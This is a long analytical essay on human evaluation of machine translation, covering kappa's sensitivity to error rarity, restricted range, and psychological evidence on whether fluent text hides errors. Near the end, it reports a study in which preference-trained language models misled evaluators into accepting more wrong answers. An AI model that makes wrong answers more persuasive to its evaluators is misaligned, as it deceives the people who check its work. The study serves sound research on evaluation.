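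The researchers measured agreement by the Pearson correlation between annotators' scores, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. They calculated it on a fixed set of translations that every annotator for a language had to score. The correlation was lowest for English to Maasai, at 0.17, and highest for English to Egyptian Arabic, at 0.96. They conclude that the number of errors in a translation direction does not predict agreement.

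Their figures support the idea slightly more than that. Across the twelve directions with an agreement figure, the correlation between errors per segment and agreement is 0.39, which is weak for so few points. Without Egyptian Arabic, where a simple rule about the wrong variety of Arabic decided most scores, the correlation rises to 0.63, meaning people agreed more where there were more errors. But dropping a point after seeing the data is a poor test, and scores also tend to correlate better when the translations vary widely in quality.

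A bigger obstacle is that each translation direction had its own annotators. Agreement was 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.28 for English to Japanese, which had about 40 annotators each, and 0.64 for English to Ukrainian, which had only two. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) shows how much the choice of annotators can matter. Under the same ESA protocol, a more carefully selected group marked 3.34 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 for WMT's annotators, and took a median of 2.46 minutes per segment instead of 34 seconds. Almaghout and colleagues also found that agreement varies substantially with the annotation scheme, the language pair and the subject matter. Any of these differences could hide an effect of fluency in comparisons across languages or years.

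A fair test would use one language direction and one group of annotators, and calculate agreement separately for each system. The 2025 judgements would allow this because they are public and include two annotations for every segment. The 2026 release is about the same size, with 102,060 annotated items from 383 people according to *In the Blind*. But its annotators saw competing translations of the same text together, so a weak translation might make a strong one's errors easier or harder to notice.

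### The comparisons side by side

The table gives overall agreement wherever the researchers published it. The Irish study has no overall figure, so the table gives its agreement on grammar. The WMT rows compare years instead of systems, and the judges were not the same in both years.

| Comparison | Weaker system or earlier year | Stronger system or later year | Change | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
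| Klubička and colleagues, English to Croatian, any errors | 0.80 | 0.51 | −0.29 | 100 sentences per system |
| Klubička and colleagues, English to Croatian, all errors | 0.56 | 0.44 | −0.12 | 100 sentences per system |
| Mutal and colleagues, German to French | 0.332 | 0.166 | −0.17 | 143 differences per system |
| Ye and Toral, English to Chinese, before discussion | 0.31 | 0.22 | −0.09 | 40 sentences per system |
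| Ye and Toral, English to Chinese, after discussion | 0.45 | 0.43 | −0.02 | 100 sentences per system |
| Lankford and colleagues, English to Irish, grammar | 0.867 | 0.895 | +0.03 | 20 sentences per system |
| WMT rankings, Czech and German, 2011 and 2016 | 0.39 | 0.37 | −0.02 | 42,397 repeated comparisons in 2016 |
| WMT rankings, eight shared directions, 2015 and 2016 | 0.423 | 0.366 | −0.06 | 54,399 repeated comparisons in 2016 |

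## Could the statistic itself produce the drop?

In the Croatian, Swiss and Chinese studies, annotators objected to less of the better system's output. Kappa depends on how common errors are, so it can fall even when annotators judge each passage as well as before. This effect could explain nearly all of the drop at Swiss Post and the drop in the Croatian "all errors" row. It poorly explains the drop from 0.80 to 0.51 in the Croatian "any errors" row, but the 0.80 may depend on as few as three sentences.

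### Equally good annotators, rarer errors

Suppose that two annotators say whether each sentence contains an error, and that there is a right answer. Their agreement then depends on three quantities:

- *p*, the prevalence, is the share of sentences that contain an error.
- *Se*, the sensitivity, is the probability that an annotator marks a sentence that contains one.
- *Sp*, the specificity, is the probability that an annotator leaves a correct sentence unmarked.

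Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, uses these quantities to work out how often two raters should agree. The result is simplest if both annotators have the same sensitivity and specificity and decide independently. Each annotator marks a share *q* of the sentences, which includes the faulty ones they catch and the correct ones they mark by mistake:

q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

The probability that both mark the same sentence is p·Se² + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)². If they placed their marks at random, it would be q². Subtracting one from the other leaves p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1)². The annotators also agree on unmarked sentences more often than chance, by the same amount, so Po − Pe is twice this figure. Chance agreement Pe is q² + (1 − q)², which makes 1 − Pe equal to 2q(1 − q). Dividing the first result by the second gives:

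kappa = p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1)² / [q(1 − q)]

The table shows what happens to annotators who catch 80% of faulty sentences and leave 90% of correct ones alone.

| Sentences with an error | Raw agreement | Kappa | Share of marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.69 | 0.13 | 99% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.49 | 89% |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.31 | 47% |
| 2% | 0.82 | 0.10 | 14% |

As the share of faulty sentences falls below 50%, raw agreement rises slightly while kappa drops sharply. For example, if 20 of 1,000 sentences are faulty, each of two annotators might mark 16 of the faulty ones and 98 of the 980 correct ones. Their false alarms fall mostly on different sentences, so only about 23 of each annotator's 114 marks match the other's.

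Another way of writing the formula makes the cause easier to see. With J standing for Se + Sp − 1:

kappa = J² / [J² + Sp(1 − Sp)/p + Se(1 − Se)/(1 − p)]

When errors are rare, dividing by *p* makes the false-alarm term, Sp(1 − Sp)/p, very large. When nearly every sentence is faulty, the term for missed errors grows instead. If annotators never mark a correct sentence as faulty, the false-alarm term is zero, and kappa rises as errors become rarer. With a sensitivity of 0.8, it rises from 0.67 at 50% prevalence to 0.78 at 10% and 0.80 at 2%.

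So rarity lowers kappa only if annotators raise false alarms. Untranslated words were rare in the Croatian study, but an annotator is unlikely to mistake a Croatian word for an English one. In Klubička's counts for the phrase-based system, one annotator marked 8 untranslated words and the other 9, and kappa was still 0.86.

The formula treats all faulty sentences as equally difficult. But annotators probably tend to miss the same hard errors, so they agree more than the formula predicts.

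### The kappa paradox

Medical researchers have argued about this behaviour for decades, because they often have to classify rare conditions. In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* relates them to the balance and symmetry of the two raters' totals.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which examiners rated 60 eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no" and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. They agreed on "yes" 52 times and on "no" once, and kappa was 0.18. If the 53 agreements had split almost evenly between the two ratings (27 and 26), kappa would have been 0.77.

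The other paradox is that kappa can be higher for raters whose "yes" totals differ more. Gwet compares two sets of 100 cases, both with a raw agreement of 0.60. In the first set, one rater says "yes" 60 times and the other 70 times, and kappa is 0.13. In the second, the totals are 60 and 30, and kappa is 0.26.

Researchers have proposed replacements. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin introduced a prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa in 1993. For two categories it is simply 2Po − 1, so it depends only on raw agreement. Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps the form of kappa but sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where *q* is the average share of items that the raters mark. This makes chance agreement small when marks are rare, whereas kappa makes it large. For the same annotators as before, the three coefficients are:

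| Sentences with an error | Kappa | Adjusted kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Gwet argues that common sense requires raters with high sensitivity and specificity to get a high coefficient whether what they are looking for is rare or common, and that kappa fails this test. James notes that some language researchers with very unbalanced data now report Gwet's AC1 alongside kappa.

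Kappa's defenders reply that a low value can be correct. At a prevalence of 2%, six out of seven marks in the example are false alarms, so a mark from one annotator is weak evidence that the sentence is faulty. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that kappa is 0 when two raters' answers are not associated, while AC1 can then be positive or negative. Two annotators who each marked a random 5% of sentences without reading them would get a kappa of 0, an adjusted kappa of 0.81 and an AC1 of 0.90.

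Both sides have a point, because they want kappa to measure different things. Kappa describes how well the marks separate faulty sentences from correct ones in a particular set of translations. That is useful to anyone who wants to rely on the marks, but a fall in kappa does not show that the annotators found the errors harder to judge.

Adjusted kappa and AC1 would not settle the question about fluency either, because they can hide a real decline in annotators' ability to spot errors. Suppose that a better system cuts the share of faulty sentences from 50% to 10%, and that its fluency lowers the annotators' sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.5, so that they miss half of the faulty sentences. Adjusted kappa still rises from 0.50 to 0.58, and AC1 from 0.50 to 0.72. Kappa falls to 0.12, whereas the lower share of faulty sentences alone would have reduced it to 0.31.

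F1 doesn't solve the problem. Even if the annotators' skill stays the same, F1 over sentences falls from 0.72 when 50% of sentences contain errors to 0.20 when 2% do, because a larger share of each annotator's marks are false alarms that the other doesn't repeat.

### Scores and rankings

Reliability statistics for scores have a similar weakness, known as restricted range. James describes the intraclass correlation, a common statistic of this kind, as the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. If the items become more alike and the annotators stay as imprecise as before, that share shrinks. Krippendorff's alpha and the ordinary correlation between two annotators also shrink.

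Suppose each annotator's score is the translation's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the true quality of a weak system's translations varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation between two annotators is 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.80. If the true quality of a strong system's translations varies with a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation is 5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.20. In both cases, the two annotators' scores differ by about 11 points on average.

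The same thing happens when annotators choose the better of two nearly equal translations, because small errors of judgement decide the answer. The table gives the expected agreement, assuming that true quality and the annotators' errors are normally distributed and that there are no ties.

| Spread of true quality | Correlation or alpha for scores | Kappa for choosing the better translation |
|---|---|---|
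| Twice the annotators' error | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Equal to it | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Half of it | 0.20 | 0.13 |

If one judge calls two nearly equal translations a tie and another slightly prefers one, the kappa WMT used for its rankings also counted this as a full disagreement. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) warns that, as systems improve, noise in human evaluation may outweigh the real differences between them.

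Restricted range would also complicate an analysis of WMT's 2025 scores. Calculating the correlation between annotators separately for each system would probably give lower values for the best systems, whose translations are mostly good. The average gap between two annotators' scores is a safer measure, though it will shrink if both often give the maximum of 100.

### How much rarity could explain at Swiss Post

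At Swiss Post, Mutal and colleagues found kappas of 0.332 for statistical machine translation and 0.166 for neural. A majority of the three translators would have changed 68.5% of the statistical passages and 14.7% of the neural ones. Nobody knows how many passages needed changing, but we can estimate the number from the majority votes if we assume a level of skill for the translators.

If each translator changed 80% of the passages that needed it and 17% of those that didn't, whichever system produced them, a majority of the three would change 90% and 8% respectively. To produce the published majorities, about 74% of the statistical passages and 9% of the neural ones must then have needed changing. With these values, the formula gives kappas of 0.33 and 0.18, very close to the published ones. The rarity of neural passages that needed changing could therefore account for about nine tenths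 of the fall in kappa.

But this close fit is weak evidence, because the calculation has four unknowns (sensitivity, specificity and the two prevalences) and the study provides only four figures to match. The result also depends heavily on how often translators change harmless wording. If they left 95% of acceptable passages unchanged, a sensitivity of 0.76 would still give the published kappa of 0.33 for the statistical output, but the predicted kappa for the neural output would be 0.49. Agreement should then have risen, and rarity could explain none of the fall.

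A false-alarm rate of 17% is believable here, because most of the neural passages were paraphrases and professional translators have their own preferences. However, the researchers did not measure the rate directly. They could have done so by mixing in passages from the official translation, highlighted in the same red, and counting how many the translators wanted to change.

The published figures limit how far raw agreement can have fallen. If the three translators said "change" about equally often, any two of them gave the same answer on roughly 67% to 77% of the statistical passages and 63% to 77% of the neural ones. Raw agreement may have fallen somewhat, stayed the same or risen, but it cannot have halved as kappa did.

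### Why the Croatian "any errors" drop is different

Rarity works in the opposite direction in the Croatian "any errors" row, where kappa fell from 0.80 for the phrase-based system to 0.51 for the neural one. The annotators marked 317 and 264 errors in 100 sentences from the phrase-based system, or about three per sentence, so almost every sentence probably contained at least one error.

Klubička and colleagues don't report how many sentences each annotator left unmarked, but the totals allow a rough estimate. If the marks had fallen on sentences at random, the two annotators would have left about 4 and 7 phrase-based sentences unmarked, and about 17 and 27 neural ones. Real errors cluster in difficult sentences, so the true numbers are probably somewhat higher.

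A large majority of sentences in both outputs therefore contained errors, though the neural output was closer to an even split between sentences with and without errors. For annotators with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the formula gives a kappa of 0.13 when 95% of sentences contain errors and 0.35 when 80% do. By this reasoning, the phrase-based system should have had a lower kappa than the neural system, and far below 0.80.

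One complication is that sensitivity to a faulty *sentence* depends on how many errors it contains. An annotator who catches 80% of individual errors will mark a sentence with one error 80% of the time, but a sentence with three errors 99% of the time. This could help the phrase-based system's kappa, depending on how the errors cluster:

- If errors fell on sentences at random, annotators who caught 80% of them and raised no false alarms would have a kappa of about 0.53 for the phrase-based output and 0.66 for the neural output. Agreement would still rise.
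- Suppose instead that 95 phrase-based sentences had three errors each and 5 had none, while 40 neural sentences had three errors, 40 had one and 20 had none. Kappa would then fall from 0.86 to 0.67 with no change in the annotators' skill.

The second pattern is invented and rather extreme, but it shows that counting by sentence could produce part of the drop. The public annotations in *mqm eng cro* contain the number of marks in each sentence, so a recount could show which pattern is closer to the real data.

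The 0.80 is also fragile. When nearly all sentences contain errors, kappa depends almost entirely on the few that don't. For example, kappa would be 0.80 if, out of 100 sentences, both annotators marked 97, both left 2 unmarked and they disagreed about 1. If they also disagreed about one of the 97, kappa would fall to 0.66, about the same as the published value for the factored system.

Other splits also give 0.80, including one with 9 sentences that both annotators left unmarked and 4 disagreements. The split affects whether the drop to 0.51 could be due to chance. If the 0.80 comes from 2 unmarked sentences and 1 disagreement, the drop of 0.29 is about 1.3 times its standard error. With 9 and 4, it is about twice its standard error, which is borderline by the usual test. Both figures are approximate and treat the two sets of translations as separate samples.

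### Where rarity does fit the Croatian figures

The "all errors" row is a better candidate, because any one category of error is absent from most sentences. Suppose that the row combines about twenty yes-or-no decisions per sentence, one for each category. The annotators then answered "yes" to about 15% of them for the phrase-based system and 8% for the neural one. A sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.97, held constant throughout, would give the following kappas:

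| | Phrase-based | Factored | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from rarity alone | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Published, all errors | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

Only the factored system's published kappa differs noticeably from the estimate, at 0.05 lower. An annotator who puts an error in the wrong category creates a miss in one category and a false alarm in another, so a false-alarm rate of 3% is plausible. The drop in this row can therefore be explained without fluency, although fluency could still contribute.

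The English-to-Chinese study shows that rarer errors need not lower kappa much. Ye and Toral's annotators marked 31% fewer errors in the Transformer's output than in the recurrent system's, but kappa fell only from 0.45 to 0.43. Ye had streamlined the Croatian study's code for calculating agreement, so the two studies probably counted agreement in much the same way. If we again assume twenty decisions per sentence, a false-alarm rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.55 would give a kappa of 0.45 for the recurrent system and 0.44 for the Transformer. The annotators had agreed on how to mark difficult cases before they started, which may have kept false alarms down.

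Rarity is a less convincing explanation for word order, where Croatian kappa fell from 0.56 for the phrase-based system to 0.33 for the factored one. Annotator 1 marked 26 word-order errors for the phrase-based system and 25 for the factored one, while annotator 2 marked 16 and 8. Unequal totals limit how high kappa can go. If neither annotator marked more than one word-order error per sentence, kappa could reach at most 0.70 for the phrase-based system and 0.41 for the factored one, and only if annotator 1 marked every sentence that annotator 2 did. The published values are about 80% of the maximum for both systems, so the fall came from annotator 2 marking far fewer errors for the factored system, while the marks annotator 2 did make still mostly matched annotator 1's.

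## Do people miss more errors when a text reads smoothly?

To measure how many errors annotators overlook, researchers need texts whose errors they already know. A fall in kappa does not show that annotators are overlooking more. Psychologists have long run such tests with short trivia questions, and a few researchers have done something similar with machine translations. People overlook wrong words that fit their context, often about half the time, but there is much less evidence that the smoothness of the surrounding text hides them.

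### Ease of reading and belief

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy a text feels to read. Clear type and previous exposure to the same words both make reading easier. According to a common theory, people take this ease as a sign that the content is familiar, and they are more willing to believe what seems familiar. An annotator who relied on this feeling would check a smooth translation less carefully than a clumsy one.

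Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", shown on a white screen, were true. The students judged more statements true when the words were in blue or red, which stood out clearly, than when in green, yellow or light blue. The difference was small (d = 0.13).

Even this small effect is in doubt. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) tried to reproduce a later version of the colour experiment in two online studies. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast made reading easier, but they were no more likely to believe them. After combining their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

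Repetition has a more dependable effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated statements they had seen before 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones, after a correction for the inflated results of small studies. But annotators usually have not read a translation before, and repetition may also strengthen readers' memory of the facts.

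An experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) is a closer parallel because it varied the wording. According to Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, people in the experiment were more likely to accept a saying that rhymed, such as "woes unite foes", than one with the same meaning that did not.

Most participants in these experiments had nothing to check the statements against. But annotators have the source text next to the translation, so ease of reading can mislead them only if it stops them from comparing the two properly.

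### Wrong words that fit the sentence

If a quiz asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people usually answer "two", even if they know the biblical story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. In the original 1981 experiments, Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable as written. The participants still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, although they knew the relevant facts. The illusion disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses.

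Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, made the right response easier to give by always offering "can't say" as an option. In their first experiment, 98 students answered 40 questions, half of which contained a wrong name or detail. The students chose "can't say" for 39% of the distorted questions and 11% of the undistorted ones. They gave the tempting answer to 49% of the distorted questions. If "can't say" is treated as marking an error, their sensitivity was 0.39 and their specificity 0.89.

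Lack of effort does not explain most of these misses. In later experiments, Speckmann and Unkelbach let participants win or lose money on their answers, and the illusion shrank only slightly. Lack of knowledge also explains little. When the researchers excluded questions whose facts a participant turned out not to know, the rate of tempting answers in one experiment fell only from 54% to 52%.

The meaning of the wrong word matters more. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) had people answer each question twice, first under time pressure while doing a second task, then with as much time as they wanted. People tended to miss a wrong word if it was close in meaning to the right one. For example, the error is harder to catch in a question about the glass slipper that Snow White left at the ball than in the same question about Pocahontas. Even when they had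 to hurry, people who missed the error were less confident in their answers than they were on questions without one. An annotator might likewise feel slightly uneasy about a sentence and still leave it unmarked.

All these questions were grammatical and natural, so the experiments do not compare smooth text with clumsy text. They do suggest another reason why people might miss errors in good translations. In "The pharmacy opens at twelve in Wednesdays", the incorrect word "opens" fits because pharmacies open at set times as well as close at them. A reader might miss that error just as easily in a much clumsier sentence. If so, errors from better systems are harder to notice because a larger share of them fit the context in this way, not because the sentences are fluent.

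### Does hard-to-read type make people careful?

Song and Schwarz tested ease of reading directly by printing the same questions in either black Arial or a grey script typeface. In their first experiment, with 32 students, 88% of those who read Arial missed the error in the Moses question, compared with 53% of those who read the script. In the second, 60 students answered a question about what swallowed Joshua, when the biblical figure was Jonah, and 47% missed the error in Arial, compared with 23% in the script.

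The error was the same in both typefaces, so any difference in how often people missed it must come from the reading conditions or from chance. But the hard-to-read script also made people worse at an ordinary question. In the first experiment, 88% of those who read Arial correctly named Switzerland as the country famous for cuckoo clocks, compared with 53% of those who read the script. The script seems to have made students doubt their first answer whether or not it was right.

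Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Kwon (2024), in *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)*, tested 52 people online for a class project. The share who missed the error in the Moses question was 92% in Arial and 69% in the script (p = 0.04), but the typeface made no significant difference to answers to the Switzerland question. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) reports that Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick found no effect of typeface on the Moses question. In Song and Schwarz's first experiment and in Kwon's, each person saw only one distorted question, so a few different answers would have changed the outcome.

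Replications have not supported the broader claim that hard-to-read type makes people think more carefully. The claim became famous through a 2007 experiment in which 40 Princeton students tried three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. Those who read the problems in hard-to-read type solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in normal type. When Meyer and colleagues pooled this experiment with 16 replications, for a total of 7,367 people, the averages were nearly identical, at 1.42 and 1.43. People took slightly longer over the hard-to-read type, about 53 seconds against 50.

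Meyer and colleagues trace the original result to a single problem. Only 4 of the 20 students with normal type solved it, although about half of a larger Princeton sample could. The 2007 researchers also reported that hard-to-read type helped people judge logical arguments, with an effect of 0.64 standard deviations. A large replication project called Many Labs 2 found an effect of −0.03, according to FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. In *Demotivated, but still attentive* (2025), people read a 2,780-word German science article in one of three typefaces. Harder-to-read type also made no difference there, either to how often their minds wandered or to how well they understood the text.

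These failures count against the idea that any difficulty in reading makes people more careful. They are weaker evidence about clumsy translations, because bad grammar, unlike a faint typeface, gives an annotator a reason to suspect other errors. Someone who notices "in Wednesdays" has learned that the system makes mistakes and may sensibly check the rest of the sentence against the German.

### Searching for something rare

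Better systems also make fewer errors, and people often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe and others suggest that when targets are rare, people mainly become more reluctant to report one, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms.

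An annotator who has just read ten good sentences might skim the eleventh. Annotators would then miss more errors as systems improved, even if the sentences read no more smoothly than before. This probably had little effect on the Croatian result, because most of the neural sentences still contained an error and the annotators saw them next to the output of the two weaker systems. It is a more serious concern in current evaluations, where an annotator may read a long stretch of text without finding an error.

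### Students correcting Google Translate

*The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) comes close to measuring missed errors in machine translation. In a 2014 study, 43 Japanese students corrected Google's statistical translation of a 486-word English text about Steve Jobs. For the new study, 28 students with a similar level of English corrected Google's neural translation of the same text. Yamada identified the errors in both translations and counted how many of the major ones the students fixed.

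| | Statistical translation | Neural translation |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the machine's output | 31 | 10 |
| Minor errors in the machine's output | 12 | 17 |
| Major errors corrected, average per student | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Major errors left, average per student | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Share of major errors corrected | 78% | 68% |

The students corrected a smaller share of the neural system's major errors, as we would expect if people miss more errors in smooth text. But they still left fewer than half as many major errors in the final text, because the neural system had made far fewer.

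The evidence for a difference in correction rates is weak. Yamada describes the rate for neural output as poorer in the abstract, but reports in the conclusion that the difference was not significant. The neural translation contained only ten major errors, so the gap amounts to one error per student. The two groups also studied at different universities, three years apart.

The mix of errors could explain the gap as well as fluency could. The same two sentences caused the most trouble in both versions of the text. Suppose the neural system had removed 21 of the 31 major errors, leaving the ten hardest, and students were as good at correcting each error as before. If students in 2014 had corrected 82% of the 21 easier errors and 68% of the ten hard ones, their overall rate would have been the published 78%. With only the hard errors left, the rate would fall to 68% without any error becoming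 harder to see. The real errors did not match up so neatly, but a different mix of errors could still lower the correction rate in this way.

Those two sentences also show that people who fail to correct an error may still have noticed it. In one, the English says that Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to" NeXT Computer, but the Japanese says that he moved there. This sentence contained 38% of all the errors the students left, and they changed it less than the average sentence, so most probably saw nothing wrong. In the other, the Japanese says that Jobs "became a member" of *Toy Story* instead of being credited as its executive producer. The students changed this sentence more than average, and some wrote that Jobs had invested money. Yamada first writes that few students could detect the error, but later concludes that they noticed a problem and could not find the right solution.

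Yamada attributes both errors mainly to the students' limited English. In 2014 Yamada had partly blamed improved fluency for the errors that students missed, but the later paper's explanation is that the neural system makes the same kinds of mistake as the students. Mistranslations, for example, made up 42% of the errors in the students' own translations. A student who misunderstands "turned to" will not notice when a machine mistranslates it in the same way, whether or not the Japanese reads smoothly. Professional annotators should know the source language better, so the result may not apply to them.

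Yamada also cites a study by Comparin and Mendes (2017) of people correcting machine translations from English into Italian. The editors corrected 85% of the errors, but a relatively large number of accuracy errors remained. That fits the idea that a wrong meaning is easier to miss than bad grammar, whichever kind of system produced the translation.

### Errors that single sentences conceal

Researchers sometimes cite Castilho and colleagues' 2017 paper, *Is Neural Machine Translation the New State of the Art?*, for the claim that errors are harder to identify in neural output because it is more fluent. Castilho and colleagues compared neural and statistical systems in three studies and found gains in fluency but inconsistent results for accuracy and correction effort. Those results are at most indirect evidence about missed errors, because effort depends on how hard an error is to fix as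 well as how hard it is to see.

*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) is among the papers that cite this claim, and its own experiment shows a different way people can miss errors. Professional translators compared human and machine translations of Chinese news into English, both as single sentences in random order and as whole documents. Some saw the Chinese and chose the more accurate translation, while others saw only the English and chose the better-written one.

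| | Prefer machine | Tie | Prefer human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When judging accuracy, the translators had no significant preference between human and machine translations of single sentences, but they preferred the human translations of whole documents. One article was about an app called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation contained three different names for it, "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who reads only one sentence of the article cannot notice this inconsistency.

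Better fluency probably doesn't explain why the machine did well on single sentences, because translators who judged only the English found its sentences less fluent than the human ones. Läubli and colleagues suggest that it may have done well because its translations were more literal. Most of the people who judged accuracy were native Chinese speakers, who may have found wording close to the Chinese more acceptable.

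### Fluent output with the wrong meaning

The danger of smooth text depends partly on how often it is wrong. In *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019) estimated how often systems produce a well-formed sentence that does not preserve the meaning of the original. They compared 18 neural and 18 statistical systems that translated talks from six languages into English. A program scored fluency by how probable each word was given the words before it, and accuracy by comparing the output with a human translation.

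The neural systems were consistently more prone to this kind of error. It was especially common when a system had little training data or had trained on a different kind of text. Systems adapted to the subject matter made fewer of these errors, so the errors did not become more common as translation improved.

The method is rough, particularly for fluency. Martindale and colleagues tested it on translations that people had rated, 57% of them as fluent. The program correctly labelled 89% of the fluent translations, but only 61% of those it labelled fluent really were. This implies that it also labelled as fluent about three quarters of the translations that people had not found fluent. The program was much better at detecting wrong meanings, but those tests used pairs of unrelated sentences. It would probably have labelled a translation with one wrong verb, like the pharmacy sentence, as accurate.

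*Fluency Over Adequacy*, a 2018 pilot study by Martindale and Carpuat, found that users reacted strongly to translations that read badly but were surprisingly unconcerned about translations with the wrong meaning. In their 2019 paper, Martindale and colleagues warn that a fluent mistranslation may be most misleading when the sentences around it are both fluent and correct. This is becoming more common as systems improve. But users who lose little trust after a mistranslation may have noticed it and not minded, so trust is an imperfect measure of missed errors.

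### Confident and persuasive text

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed language models to write more or less assertively and asked people to mark the errors in the answers. The annotators were less likely to identify factual errors in assertive answers. This study comes closer than the translation studies to varying style alone, but the models wrote new answers for each style, so the factual errors were not identical across styles.

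In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues studied models before and after training on human preferences, which teaches a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted by 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and 18 points for computer programs. This is not evidence about fluency alone, because the trained models could have become more persuasive in other ways, for example by organising arguments better or writing programs that were harder to read.

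Both studies used models that are now well out of date. For current translation systems, the best clues come from how much error counts vary with the annotator. The carefully selected annotators in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* marked about five times as many errors as WMT's did. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, annotators who reviewed earlier marks found errors that the first pass had missed. Ordinary annotation of current output therefore probably misses many errors, although stricter standards could explain some of the extra marks in both cases. Neither comparison shows whether people miss more errors because the output is fluent.

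### Missed errors and high agreement

People could miss more errors in fluent text without agreeing less. Suppose two annotators each notice a given error with probability *d*, independently, and mark every error they notice. The probability that only annotator A marks it is d(1 − d), and the same is true for B, so they disagree with probability 2d(1 − d).

| Chance of noticing, *d* | Both mark it | Only one marks it | Neither marks it | Span F1 |
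|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 10% | Under 1% | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 16% | 48% | 36% | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 1% | 18% | 81% | 0.10 |

Annotators disagree most often about an error when each has an even chance of noticing it. If smoother text lowers that chance from 0.95 to 0.60, disagreement rises from 10% to 48%. If the chance falls further, to 0.10, disagreement drops to 18% because both annotators usually miss the error and accept the faulty passage.

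F1 does not recover in this way, because it excludes passages that neither annotator marked. With no false alarms, the share of A's marks that B also made is *d*, so F1 keeps falling as errors become harder to notice. Two researchers could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same marks if one reports raw agreement and the other reports F1.

Figures from Carl and Toledo Báez's *Machine translation errors and the translation process* illustrate the pattern. Eight professional translators marked errors in a Spanish machine translation of six short English texts, and 16 students did the same for a Chinese one. On average, about 3 of the 8 professionals (36%) marked each word that anyone had marked, compared with 3.4 of the 16 students (21%). If every such word had the same chance of a mark, two professionals would disagree on about 46% of these words and two students on about 34%. The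 students would agree more often because a larger share of them left each word unmarked. Some annotators may have seen a word and accepted it, so these percentages do not measure noticing alone.

In practice some errors are much easier to notice than others, which can raise agreement further. Take 100 errors and two annotators who each find 60 of them on average:

| | Both find | Only one finds | Neither finds | Span F1 |
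|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each error has a 60% chance of being noticed | 36 | 48 | 16 | 0.60 |
| 50 errors are obvious; the others have a 20% chance | 52 | 16 | 32 | 0.87 |

With the uneven mix, the annotators agree far more, but the number of errors they both miss doubles. The overlap between their marks would not reveal this. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. The same method can estimate the total number of errors by multiplying the two annotators' totals and dividing by the number of errors that both found. For the even mix this gives 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, which is correct. For the uneven mix it gives 60 × 60 / 52, or about 69, which leaves out nearly a third of the errors.

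In the extreme case, no annotator notices a certain kind of error. Their marks, and therefore kappa, alpha and F1, are then the same as if those errors did not exist. Something close to this happened in Lommel and colleagues' study, where two of the three annotators overlooked the "Es".

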